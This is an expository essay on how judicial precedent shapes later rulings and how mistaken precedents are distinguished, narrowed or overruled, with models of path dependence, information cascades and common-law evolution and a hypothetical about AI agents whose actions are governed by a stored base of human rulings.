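# How early rulings shape later ones in systems of precedent, and how they can be undone

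## What precedent is and how a ruling is followed, limited or overruled

A precedent is an earlier ruling that later decisions in similar cases follow or must take into account. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges decide cases partly by looking at earlier rulings, and large areas of law (contract, civil wrongs, trusts) developed almost entirely from such rulings. Lawyers call the practice of following precedent stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. It lets people predict how a court will treat them, but it also means that an early mistake can guide decisions for decades.

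According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the modern common law requires later courts to follow earlier rulings even when those rulings were wrong under the law of their own day. Courts could have applied stare decisis only where the law gave no single right answer, and treated mistaken rulings as having no force. The common law instead gives some courts a limited power to overrule mistaken rulings, so correcting them depends a good deal on how well that power works.

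Most judgments create no precedent, because the parties disagree only about who did what. A precedent comes from a dispute over the law. Its binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, the rule or principle that explains the result. Everything else the judges say about the law is *obiter dicta*, which later courts may disregard. Judges rarely label the ratio, so later judges have to work it out, with some latitude. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that had a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable to her although they had no contract. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. How far a first ruling reaches depends heavily on which reading later judges choose.

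### Who binds whom

Vertical stare decisis is the duty of a lower court to follow a higher one. Neuberger set out how this works in England in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Willers v Joyce* (2016). The Supreme Court's rulings bind the Court of Appeal, the rulings of both courts bind High Court judges, and the rulings of all three bind circuit judges.

Horizontal stare decisis, where a court follows its own decisions, is looser and varies from court to court. The Court of Appeal must follow its past decisions unless two of them conflict, one is inconsistent with a higher court's ruling, or the earlier judges ruled *per incuriam*, meaning they overlooked an authority that should have governed the case. A High Court judge should generally follow another High Court judge's decision but may depart from it for a powerful reason.

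Some precedents are only persuasive, which means a court has to take them seriously but may still reject them. The main English examples are the decisions of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories. These decisions carry great weight because nearly all the judges who sit on the Committee are also Supreme Court justices, and it almost always applies the common law. However, they do not ordinarily bind English judges because the Committee is not a UK court.

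Under vertical stare decisis, a judge must follow a binding ruling, even one he correctly believes is wrong, until a higher court overrules it. In the *Spectrum Plus* litigation, which Neuberger recounts, a trial judge followed a recent Privy Council decision instead of older, contrary Court of Appeal rulings. The House of Lords, then the highest court, eventually agreed with him about the law and overruled the Court of Appeal's decisions, but a majority of the Law Lords made clear that he should have followed them.

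### Distinguishing, narrowing and overruling

A later court that dislikes a precedent can respond in three ways. One is to distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters, while leaving the precedent standing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it, even though she acted in good faith. In a later case, another recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may distinguish the first case and let her keep the property.

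A court that distinguishes a precedent works under two formal limits. Its new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add at least one more, and it must still give the old result on the old facts. A court therefore cannot distinguish a precedent by pointing to a feature that the first case also had, because that would imply that the first court got the balance wrong. Within those limits, any court may distinguish a precedent, including courts too junior to overrule it.

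Narrowing means restating what the earlier ruling stands for, so that it governs fewer cases. A court that narrows openly revises the rule, whereas one that distinguishes may only be setting it aside for one set of facts. The two are hard to separate, though, because every distinction that later courts accept trims the old rule a little. In *Departing from Precedent*, Reed (2023), speaking as head of the UK Supreme Court, said that in many cases the court prefers to refine or qualify the principles in an earlier decision.

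A court can reject the reasoning behind a precedent and still keep the precedent. *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (Burrows, 2024) describes how this happened with *Anns v Merton*, in which the House of Lords held that local authority building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants whose building had defective foundations. The judges applied a general two-stage test, considering first whether the loss was foreseeable and then whether any policy reason stood against liability. The House firmly rejected that test in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), but building inspectors still owed the duty because the House had not changed the rule about them. It did not overturn that rule until *Murphy v Brentwood*, some 13 years after *Anns*.

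A court overrules an earlier ruling when it declares that the ruling is no longer to be followed, as the House did in *Murphy*. A court may overrule the decisions of courts below it and, within limits, its own. Disagreement alone is not usually enough. For Burrows, a serving justice, the main questions are how clear it is with hindsight that the earlier decision was wrong and how much disruption overruling it would cause. A ruling becomes entrenched as it grows harder or more disruptive to change over time. Reed says that old precedents tend to be harder to reopen because more people are likely to have relied on them. Burrows accepts that such reliance can make overruling more disruptive but doubts that age matters in itself.

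### Why overruling reaches back in time

When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to events before the ruling as well as after it. This practice, called retroactive overruling, comes from an old theory about what judges do. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), Blackstone held that judges declare the law and do not make it. If an earlier decision turned out to be manifestly absurd or unjust, later judges were to declare "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was *not law*". On this view, overruling corrects a mistake about what the law was all along. The US Supreme Court's *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965) summarizes the theory as holding that an overruled decision was "consequently never the law". It contrasts this with the view of the philosopher John Austin, who thought that judges do make law where existing law has gaps, and that an overruled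 decision was law until it was overruled. Judges now mostly describe their work as Austin did. Yet, as *The Declaratory Fiction*, an article in the *King's Law Journal*, points out, they still apply their rulings retroactively, so in practice they follow the declaratory theory they say they reject. The alternative is prospective overruling, which applies the new rule only to later events.

### How the House of Lords bound and freed itself

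English judges treated precedent with great respect for most of the nineteenth century, but the House of Lords did not make its duty to follow its own decisions absolute until April 1898, in *London Street Tramways v London County Council*, usually called *London Tramways*. According to Langbein (1968), in *Modern Jurisprudence in the House of Lords*, the council had used a statutory power to take over a company's tramways. The council wanted to pay the construction cost less depreciation, while the company wanted a price based on the lines' earnings. The House had rejected the earnings method four years earlier, in a dispute between the same parties, so the company could win only if the House departed from that ruling.

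Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, held that the House could not correct its own errors and that only an Act of Parliament could. He admitted that this would cause hardship in some cases, but thought it small next to the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question. He also claimed that the rule had stood for centuries. Langbein reports that scholars did not believe this, and that even a *Law Quarterly Review* note that welcomed the result found the claim contrary to the evidence. Langbein mainly objects that Halsbury saw nothing between a law without authorities and a law wholly fixed by them, although American courts had been overruling their own decisions for decades.

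It is hard to say how much harm the rule did. The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson argued in 1961 that the House had very rarely refused to follow itself before 1898, so losing the power mattered little. However, the jurist Arthur Goodhart found six cases in a single 1926 volume of law reports in which one or more judges said they might have decided differently if no precedent had bound them. Those cases came from lower courts, so they bear on binding precedent in general more than on *London Tramways*. Langbein thought the largest effect was on cases people never brought because they were sure to lose. That is plausible, but nobody can count those cases.

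A better documented effect is strained distinguishing. Because the Law Lords could not overrule a precedent they did not want to follow, they resorted to finding thin differences between it and the new case, which Reed, borrowing the phrase, calls "judicial gymnastics". Nobody could predict which differences would count, so this too made the law less certain and partly defeated the purpose of the rule against overruling.

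On 26 July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Gardiner (1966), read out what is now known as the Practice Statement, though no pending case raised the issue. It said the Law Lords would still treat their former decisions as "normally binding" but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would keep in mind the danger of upsetting past contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. Smith (1967), in *The Passing of the Doctrine of Stare Decisis*, explained that the House of Lords could do this because it was still a House of Parliament even when hearing appeals, and a statute of 1876 let it settle its own procedure.

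The Law Lords were slow to use the power. Burrows finds the first explicit use in 1972, in the case of a six-year-old boy injured after straying onto a live electric railway line beside which the fence had been broken for months. A House of Lords decision of 1929 had held that occupiers of land owed trespassers no duty of care, and the House overruled it. Burrows counts 14 explicit uses up to 2009, when the Supreme Court replaced the House as the highest court, and three more by March 2024. The true number is higher, because the judges sometimes overruled a decision without mentioning the Practice Statement.

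### Path dependence and mere persistence

The 1929 ruling on trespassers lasted 43 years, but its age alone does not show that precedent kept a wrong rule in force. A ruling may also last because it is right or because it suits the views of its time.

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order or content of its early steps. Suppose two countries have identical judges and the same hundred disputes, but the disputes reach the courts in a different order. The order made a difference if the countries end up with different rules, but not if they end up with the same ones, however old those rules are.

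Nobody can run that experiment on a real legal system, but *The Path Dependence of the Law* (Gillette, 2000) offers a more usable test, drawn from a strong reading of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Under this test, a doctrine is locked in when judges reject, or never consider, a rule that they would adopt if there were no precedent. The judges dropped the trespasser rule in 1972, so by then precedent was probably the only reason it had survived. In 1929, and perhaps for a good while after, judges might have chosen the rule even without precedent. The 43 years between those dates therefore overstate how long the rule was locked in, possibly by a lot.

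Some legal systems let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligent sterilisation, and others refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each answer may be correct given the surrounding doctrine in its own system. This difference looks like path dependence, though countries with different values could also reach different answers without it.

Path dependence is also not necessarily bad. Gillette observes that few would dispute that earlier doctrine shapes current doctrine. The claim that this makes the law worse needs its own evidence. Holmes mocked the hold of tradition in a celebrated essay, but he sometimes relied on tradition as a judge.

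### An AI precedent base

An AI system can also take guidance from past rulings through an AI precedent base, a stored collection of human rulings on particular cases that the system uses to decide new ones. The adjudicator is the person or panel that decides a case, whether a judge in court or someone ruling on what an AI should do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges with AI models. Both extend patterns in past material to new situations, and both need further guidance when that material supports several answers. Caputo treats a model's training data as a whole as the counterpart to precedent. A precedent base is narrower, a set of individual rulings that someone can look up and change. Researchers have begun to propose systems of this kind.

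The first rulings in a new AI precedent base are likely to be poor, though some will be sound. The base starts almost empty, so adjudicators have no similar cases to compare new ones with. They also have little experience of the work and cannot yet see the consequences of their rulings. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that anyone trying to regulate the future suffers from "relative ignorance of fact" and from aims that are not yet settled. Courts meet this problem whenever a new technology appears, but they can draw on centuries of rulings on related matters.

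Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, runs short of storage, finds another agent's saved memory and asks whether it may delete it. Nobody has ruled on the question before. The adjudicator says yes, because the memory is only a file. Other agents then ask whether they may overwrite such a memory or clear out a whole folder of them, and other adjudicators say yes, relying on the first ruling. These later rulings are called dependent rulings because their result or reasoning rests on an earlier one. Years later, it emerges that such memories hold instructions people rely on, such as a patient's standing request about which medicines to reorder.

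As in the ginger beer case, it is unclear how much the first ruling decided. It could cover only saved memories, anything that belongs to another agent, or any file at all. The reason given ("only a file") best fits the widest reading. A later adjudicator could narrow the ruling to memories that nobody relies on, or distinguish it because the new memory holds instructions and the first one did not.

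But if the first memory also held instructions and nobody checked, the two cases can't be distinguished on that ground. Relying on the instructions then means saying that the first ruling was wrong, which requires overruling it. Even Halsbury suggested, in *London Street Tramways v London County Council*, that a decision made in ignorance of a statute would not bind, because it rested on a mistake of fact. Overlooking the contents of a file is different from overlooking legislation, but the first adjudicator was also mistaken about what existed. Under the declaratory theory, however, overruling means that the permission was never valid, so agents that deleted memories in the meantime were in the wrong even though they did exactly what the rulings allowed.

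## Why early rulings may lock in

The adjudicators who let agents overwrite saved memories could each cite an earlier ruling, so none of them had to reconsider the question. Many legal scholars believe that common law courts often do the same, and so keep following mistaken early rulings long after judges have stopped believing in them. The standard statement of this view is Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), which argues that stare decisis makes the common law path dependent by design. She thinks the drawbacks can be significant, and that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect those drawbacks to be especially serious.

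Hathaway describes three strands of path dependence, which she calls increasing returns, evolutionary and sequencing path dependence. She takes them from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

### Increasing returns

A process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a simple example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, points out that none of the original equipment for the standard gauge is still in use, yet the gauge survives. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so any new track or train has to fit the equipment already in use.

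In the courts, the return from following precedent is mainly saved work. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) summarizes Hathaway's point that a judge who follows an earlier decision does not have to work out the answer from scratch. Each judge who does this leaves one more decision to cite, which makes the next judge more likely to do the same. But according to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, precedent may keep judges from noticing that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify following the old rule.

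A simple model using coloured balls shows how much early rulings can matter. A bag starts with one red ball and one white, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Red stands for one rule and white for its rival, and each draw represents a court copying an earlier ruling chosen at random. Over thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the first draw is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. If the first two are red, the chance is 87.5%. The hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. Real judges do not choose precedents at random, so these percentages do not describe any actual court, but early rulings will have extra weight in any process where each ruling makes similar ones more likely.

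The number of similar rulings is only part of what keeps a rule in place. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that the scope for change depends heavily on how "embedded" a rule is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. Suppose a court rules that couriers are employees, and later statutes and rulings use that status to settle who pays a courier's taxes, who insures her and who is liable for accidents she causes. Reversing the first ruling would then disrupt all of these, even if everybody agreed that it was a mistake. A court could easily overturn an equally old ruling that no other law depended on. If Bell is right, age is a poor measure of entrenchment, which fits Burrows's doubt that age matters in itself.

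### Long calm and sudden change

In the evolutionary strand, Hathaway thinks the common law stays much the same for long periods and then changes quickly when technology or society shifts. Even then, judges build the new law out of the old.

American law on workplace accidents seems to be an example of lock-in. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* describes three common law doctrines of the nineteenth century. Under them, an injured worker usually could not recover damages from his employer if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if he had accepted the danger by taking the job, or if his own carelessness had contributed. Reformers began to oppose these doctrines strongly in the first decade of the twentieth century. In 1910 New York enacted the first modern American law that compensated injured workers regardless of fault, and by the end of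 the decade 39 more states had enacted such laws.

Legislatures made this break, not courts, as one would expect if judges could not abandon the doctrines themselves. But many judges may have kept the doctrines because they thought them fair, as with the 1929 ruling on trespassers. The episode does show that a society can get rid of a rule its courts keep, if another body can change it.

Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, suggests that very inefficient rules tend to die out, which limits how bad the surviving rules are likely to be. Among the rules efficient enough to survive, the one a country ends up with depends partly on its starting point, which is often an accident. On this view, lock-in mostly preserves mediocre rules. But efficiency is a narrow standard, and an unjust precedent can last for decades. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy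 v. Ferguson* in 1896 and did not reject it in public schools until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

### The order in which cases arrive

Hathaway uses the shift from *Plessy* to *Brown* to illustrate sequencing, where the result depends on the order in which courts take up the issues. The NAACP, the civil rights organization behind the litigation, first won cases about graduate and law schools, where states plainly offered Black students nothing equal. It then used those rulings in the wider attack on segregation. The same arguments might well have failed if it had started with ordinary schools, which were the hardest case.

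The order can matter even if no judge ever changes her mind. Suppose three judges will have to decide, in separate cases, whether the volunteer stewards at a fair are its employees (call this p), whether the fair must pay them for injuries if they are employees ("if p then q"), and whether the fair must pay an injured steward (q). They hold these views:

| | Stewards are employees (p) | If they are employees, the fair must pay (if p then q) | The fair must pay (q) |
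|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. Two of the three judges think that stewards are employees, and two think that the fair must pay if they are, but two also think that the fair does not have to pay.

Now suppose the judges treat their earlier rulings as binding. In a dispute about wages, they first hold by two votes to one that stewards are employees. In the next case they hold, again by two to one, that employees in the stewards' position must receive payment. When an injured steward then sues, the two precedents together decide the case and she wins, although a majority of the judges would otherwise have ruled against her. If she had sued first, she would have lost, and the judges would later have had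 to give up one of their other two majority views. The steward wins in two of the six orders in which the three cases could arise.

The example follows a model that the political theorist Christian List published in 2004, in which a group votes on propositions one at a time but accepts whatever its earlier answers imply. Frank Easterbrook, later a federal judge, had argued in 1982 that a court that follows precedent can reach different doctrines depending on the order in which it hears cases. He concluded that doctrine can be inconsistent even if the judges are neither confused nor unprincipled.

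The order of cases also gives power to whoever controls it. A stewards' lawyer who knew the judges' views would bring the wage case first, and a shrewd fair would settle that case to keep it out of court. It is less clear that any of the results is a mistake, because every order overrides one of the three majorities and the model doesn't show which one should be overridden. Hearing all three questions together would remove the effect of timing, but the judges would still have to choose which majority to override.

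### Why the first case may be a bad guide

Lock-in would do little harm if first rulings were usually good. Lawyers have often thought they would be, because a judge deciding a real dispute can see how a rule affects actual people. Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". But Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that the real dispute may distort the rule more than it improves it.

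He starts from the fact that a rule covers many future cases, so a judge who makes one has to guess what those cases will look like. She will probably picture the case in front of her. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who went through a hurricane last week will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. People also anchor their later estimates on the first example they consider, and warning them about this does not help much. Finally, the judge tends to look for the first case's striking features in later cases.

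The duty to reach a decision makes this worse. A judge wants the right result for the people in court, but the rule that most directly produces it may give wrong results in later cases. She could in principle decide the present case wrongly for the sake of a good general rule, or announce a much narrower rule, but Schauer thinks judges more commonly adopt the rule that most directly gives the right result in the present case.

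Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case. Until then the Court had said little about libel except that the Constitution's free speech protection did not cover it. The case involved a powerful Alabama official, a jury hostile to outsiders from the North, and damages that threatened the civil rights movement. The Court held that public officials could win a libel suit only if they proved that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. No other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Schauer says the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if somebody had simply asked them for one on libel and public figures, though he does not say the rule they chose is wrong.

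That is plausible but hard to establish. American law protects speech unusually strongly in other areas, so the country's general approach may explain the rule's isolation as much as the case does. The psychological evidence is better, and some of it comes from judges, who anchor when they set damages and sentences. But setting a figure is a different task from framing a rule. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's account of the risks very persuasive but thinks his verdict on the common law may be too severe. Legislators are also prone to write rules in response to the latest scandal, so their advantage over judges may be smaller than it first appears.

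Schauer's point matters most for early rulings. The first judge to consider libel by a newspaper lacks the earlier cases that later judges can compare with their own. If she states a broad rule and later judges follow it to save work, the peculiarities of her case can determine how a whole class of disputes is decided.

### How unbiased courts can copy an error

Courts can lock in a mistake even if every judge is rational and unbiased. This can happen through what economists call an information cascade, in which earlier people's choices are such strong evidence that it makes sense for later people to ignore what they themselves know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on cascades. In one of its examples, patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

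Suppose courts decide the same legal question one after another. It has one right answer and one wrong one, and at the outset there is no reason to favour either. Each court forms a private view that is right two times in three. It can see how earlier courts ruled but not their private views. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

The first court has only its own view, so it is right with probability 2/3. The second court can work out what the first one thought. If it agrees, it rules the same way, and if it disagrees, the two views cancel out and it tosses the coin. After a right first ruling, the second court is therefore right with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. After a wrong first ruling, it is wrong with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. That gives three possibilities:

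| First two rulings | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 |

If the first two rulings agree, the odds that they are right are 2.5 to 1. If a third court privately disagrees, the odds that its own view is right, taken alone, are only 2 to 1, so it does best to follow the earlier rulings. Since it would have followed them whatever it thought, its ruling gives the fourth court no new information. The fourth court faces the same odds and follows as well, and so does every court after that. If the first two rulings conflict, they cancel out and the third court is in the same position as the first.

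The line of rulings therefore ends up wrong with probability 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. One court alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a hundred courts in a row do only slightly better than one. The cascade usually starts early, with a 78% chance that it has started after two rulings and a 95% chance after four.

Together, the courts know far more than this. If eleven of them voted on their private views without seeing one another's rulings, the majority would be wrong only about 12% of the time. The order in which they rule also matters. Suppose six courts take up the question, and the first two have the wrong view while the other four have the right one. All six rule wrongly, but they would all rule rightly if they decided in reverse order.

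If courts had to follow the first ruling, the whole line of rulings would be wrong whenever the first one was, which is 33% of the time. That is only slightly worse than when courts are free to depart from earlier rulings, because they stop doing so once the first two rulings agree.

### How a cascade ends, and why it may not

A cascade of this kind is fragile because the evidence behind the line never gets stronger than 2.5 to 1, however long the line grows. Suppose a later court has better information, perhaps because the consequences of the rule have become visible, and its private view is right 90% of the time. If that view disagrees with the line, the odds in its favor are 9 to 1, which outweighs the 2.5 to 1 behind the line. The court should then depart, and when it does it will be right about 78% of the time.

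The court will not depart from the earlier rulings if it misreads them. A court that treats every earlier ruling as an independent opinion, right two times in three, will double the odds for each one. Four rulings in agreement then seem to carry odds of 16 to 1, which already outweigh the court's own odds of 9 to 1. Ten seem to carry odds of 1,024 to 1, although eight of those courts added no information. Lawyers do tend to count this way. Lindquist and Cross (2005), in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, cite William Landes and Richard Posner's suggestion that persuasive precedents have more force when they form a "long line of decisions". A long line deserves that force if its judges reached their conclusions independently. Some judges in Goodhart's 1926 cases said they might have decided differently without precedent, which gave later courts a reason to give their rulings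 less weight.

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, apply a model of this type to American appeals courts. These courts do not bind one another, but each can treat the others' rulings as evidence of how the Supreme Court would read the law. In the model, later courts rely more and more on earlier decisions and less on their own information. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a law that six appeals courts upheld before the Supreme Court struck down one of its basic provisions. They also explain that a fragile cascade might last in practice because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree, and so is unlikely to correct them.

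The example is suggestive, but the six courts may have agreed either because they copied one another or because each found the same argument convincing. The Supreme Court may also have changed the law rather than exposed their shared mistake. It is impossible to tell from the rulings alone which happened.

The legal scholar Eric Talley doubts that cascades are common in courts. The model applies only when each court can see what earlier courts decided but not why, whereas judges publish their reasons. A judge who reads that an earlier court followed precedent reluctantly, or never heard the main argument on the other side, can discount its ruling. If every court fully disclosed its private view, evidence would keep accumulating and the courts would eventually settle on the right rule.

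Talley's objection is a serious problem for the simple model, though written opinions may not completely prevent lock-in. A busy judge may pay more attention to who won than to the details of a long opinion. A judge who follows precedent also has little reason to explain what she would have done without it. Even if each court learns the private view of the court just before it, but of no other, three mistaken courts in a row at the start can be enough to make the error permanent. The objection is therefore strongest for courts that explain their reasoning at length and admit their doubts, and much weaker where adjudicators record only a result.

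Lindquist and Cross provide a more direct test of whether precedents constrain judges more as they accumulate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had compared judges to authors who take turns writing a novel, each with less freedom than the last because there are more chapters to fit. Lindquist and Cross examined more than 700 decisions from five federal appeals courts on one phrase in a civil rights statute, from the thirty years after the Supreme Court widened the statute's reach in 1961, and measured how strongly the judges' ideology predicted their votes. Precedent's influence held steady or grew at first, as Dworkin's comparison suggests. As more cases followed, it weakened and ideology mattered more.

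A large stock of precedents may give judges more to choose from. Whatever the cause, the finding counts against the idea that judges have steadily less choice as precedents accumulate, at least in this area of law. It counts less against lock-in of the original rule, because judges could apply the 1961 reading in liberal or conservative ways for thirty years without reopening it. In a separate part of the study, which covered four appeals courts between 1984 and 1988, ideology had more effect on cases that no precedent governed. So an existing precedent does seem to restrain judges, even if later ones add no further restraint. Laboratory experiments on judges can isolate this effect better.

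### Whether anyone could have done better

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can last but question whether the results are avoidably bad. Some early choices do no harm, and others turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They consider a choice a serious error only if it was worse than an alternative people knew about and could have had. They think such errors are rare in markets, because people take care before committing themselves and spend money to undo mistakes they discover.

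By that standard, a legal scholar who blames precedent for a bad rule has to name a better one and show that courts could have adopted it. *Plessy* meets the standard because Justice Harlan set out the alternative in his 1896 dissent. The old law of workplace accidents is harder to judge, because no-fault compensation needs insurance and administration, which a court could not have created by overruling a few cases. In the steward example, there is no better answer. In the cascade, each court does the best it can with what it sees, but together the courts could have done much better by publishing their private views.

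The argument from markets also applies poorly to courts, because a judge who keeps an inferior rule normally loses nothing, while a company that keeps an inferior technology loses money. The pressure to correct the rule has to come from people it harms, who may go back to court and persuade a later judge to distinguish the old case or overrule it.

Whether the first court was at fault matters less for correction. In the storage example, the adjudicator could have avoided the mistake by opening the file before she called it only a file. Suppose instead that saved memories held nothing important at the time and began to hold people's medical instructions two years later. The first ruling would have been reasonable, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not object to it. But adjudicators would still be wrong to keep citing it after the change, and a patient whose medicines did not arrive would be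 just as badly off.

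## Why case law may correct its own mistakes

A patient whose medicines do not arrive has a reason to complain, and her complaint gives an adjudicator a reason to reconsider the ruling on saved memories. Many lawyers and economists have thought that complaints like hers gradually remove mistakes from case law.

Cardozo (1921) gave the classic statement of the idea that case law corrects itself in *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, lectures he delivered while a judge on New York's highest court. He said that good doctrine lasts, while bad doctrine is "cast off in the laboratory of the years". He also thought judges' quirks balance out, because one judge reasons from history and another from social usefulness, and one dislikes change while another is impatient for it. But he did not really explain why judges would reject bad doctrine more often than good.

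In 1973, the legal scholar Richard Posner made the more definite claim that the common law tends towards efficiency, meaning rules that maximize society's total wealth. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, quotes his reason, which is that judges can do little to change each group's slice of the pie, so "they might as well concentrate on increasing its size". According to Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, economists did not find this very convincing because it relies on judges having a taste for efficiency.

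### Why costly rules attract challenges

In 1977 Rubin and George Priest each proposed a way for case law to improve even if judges don't care about efficiency. Most disputes settle out of court, and a rule can change only when a case goes to judgment. If people litigate bad rules more often than good ones, the bad rules get more chances to change.

Priest expects this because an inefficient rule causes bigger losses, which raises the stakes in each dispute and makes people more willing to go to trial.

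Rubin's reason concerns future disputes. Suppose sparks from trains keep setting fire to crops, and the law does not make railways pay for the damage. Over the coming years the fires will cost farmers $3 million, while guards that would stop the sparks would cost the railways $1 million. An association of farmers brings a test case against an association of railways, and both think there is a 50% chance that the court will change the rule. (They can't agree to fit the guards, because neither association can bind its members.) Leaving legal fees aside, the farmers would want at least $1.5 million to drop the case, and the railways would pay at most $0.5 million. They will go to trial unless the trial would cost the two sides more than $1 million in total.

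Now suppose the law already makes railways pay, and the railways want to change it. They would drop their challenge for $0.5 million, and the farmers would pay up to $1.5 million to keep the rule. This case settles, so the good rule stays in place.

Suppose, for example, that people challenge a bad rule in 30% of years and a good one in 10%, and courts change a challenged rule half the time, whichever rule it is. Courts then replace a bad rule in 15% of years and a good one in 5%. In the long run, the good rule is in force 75% of the time, because 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75. If the law starts with the bad rule, the good rule's chance of being in force rises toward 75%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each year and half of the original gap in about 3 years.

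If courts respect precedent more and change a challenged rule only 5% of the time, the long-run share stays the same, because their reluctance protects good and bad rules equally. But closing half the gap now takes about 34 years.

| Years after starting with the bad rule | Chance the good rule is in force if courts change half of challenged rules | Chance if they change 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 4% |
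| 10 | 67% | 14% |
| 50 | 75% | 48% |
| Long run | 75% | 75% |

Miceli gets the same result from a fuller model that includes accidents and settlements. The strength of precedent affects how fast the law changes but not where it ends up. If that is right, strict precedent can make mistakes last a very long time, but not forever. In the example, a bad rule survives for about 7 years on average when courts change rules readily and about 67 years when they rarely do.

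Judges' preferences do affect the law in the long run. Suppose three-quarters of judges prefer the bad rule, and judges change only rules they dislike. Their preference exactly cancels the effect of the extra challenges to the bad rule, so the good rule is in force only half the time.

### Adding a fact the first judge missed

Rubin and Priest considered courts that replace one rule with another, but in practice courts more often distinguish a precedent than overrule it. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses a model to test whether distinguishing improves the law even when judges are biased. Unlike the courts in a cascade, the judges in this model disagree about which side to favor as well as about the right answer.

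The model concerns a dog that bites someone while off its leash. Whether the owner should have used a leash depends on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place was. Each is measured from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. If the two numbers add up to at least 1, the owner should have used a leash and should therefore pay. So the owner of a gentle dog should pay for a bite on a packed playground, but the owner of a fierce dog should not pay for a bite in an empty forest.

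In the first case, nobody raises the question of crowds, so the judge can only set a cut-off for aggressiveness and make the owners of dogs above it pay. Judges set the cut-off low if they sympathize with victims and high if they sympathize with owners. Any cut-off produces some wrong results. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all possible cases, and half of these errors go against the owner and half against the victim.

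Later a case comes up in which the location matters. The new judge has to keep the old cut-off between gentle and aggressive dogs, but she can now set a separate rule for each kind, saying how crowded a place must be before the owner pays. If the old cut-off was 0.5, an even-handed judge would make owners of gentle dogs pay only in the most crowded quarter of places, and owners of aggressive dogs pay everywhere except in the least crowded quarter. That cuts wrong decisions from a quarter of cases to an eighth.

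A biased judge can use the new fact to get his own way. Suppose a strict judge set the cut-off at 0.2, so that most owners had to pay, and his lenient successor would have chosen 0.8. The successor follows the precedent by keeping the 0.2 cut-off, but undoes most of its effect by ruling that owners of dogs above it pay only in the most crowded 36% of places.

To see whether this ruins the benefit, suppose half of all judges are strict and half are lenient, with the same preferred cut-offs as before. Wrongly excusing an owner costs society $100, because someone gets bitten, and wrongly making an owner pay costs $50, because people leash dogs needlessly. Judges can change the law without effort. The table shows the model's results for these invented figures.

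| Judge who set the rule | Judge who distinguished it | Cost of mistakes per case, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | $18.00 | $12.24 |
| Strict | Lenient | $18.00 | $22.44 |
| Lenient | Strict | $33.00 | $12.24 |
| Lenient | Lenient | $33.00 | $22.44 |
| Average | | $25.50 | $17.34 |

Distinguishing makes the law worse when a lenient judge faces a strict rule. But a strict judge is just as likely to face a lenient rule, so distinguishing leaves the law no more biased on average. It also improves the law by taking crowds into account, so its average effect is positive. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo theorem. It holds however biased the judges are, provided that changing the law takes them little effort.

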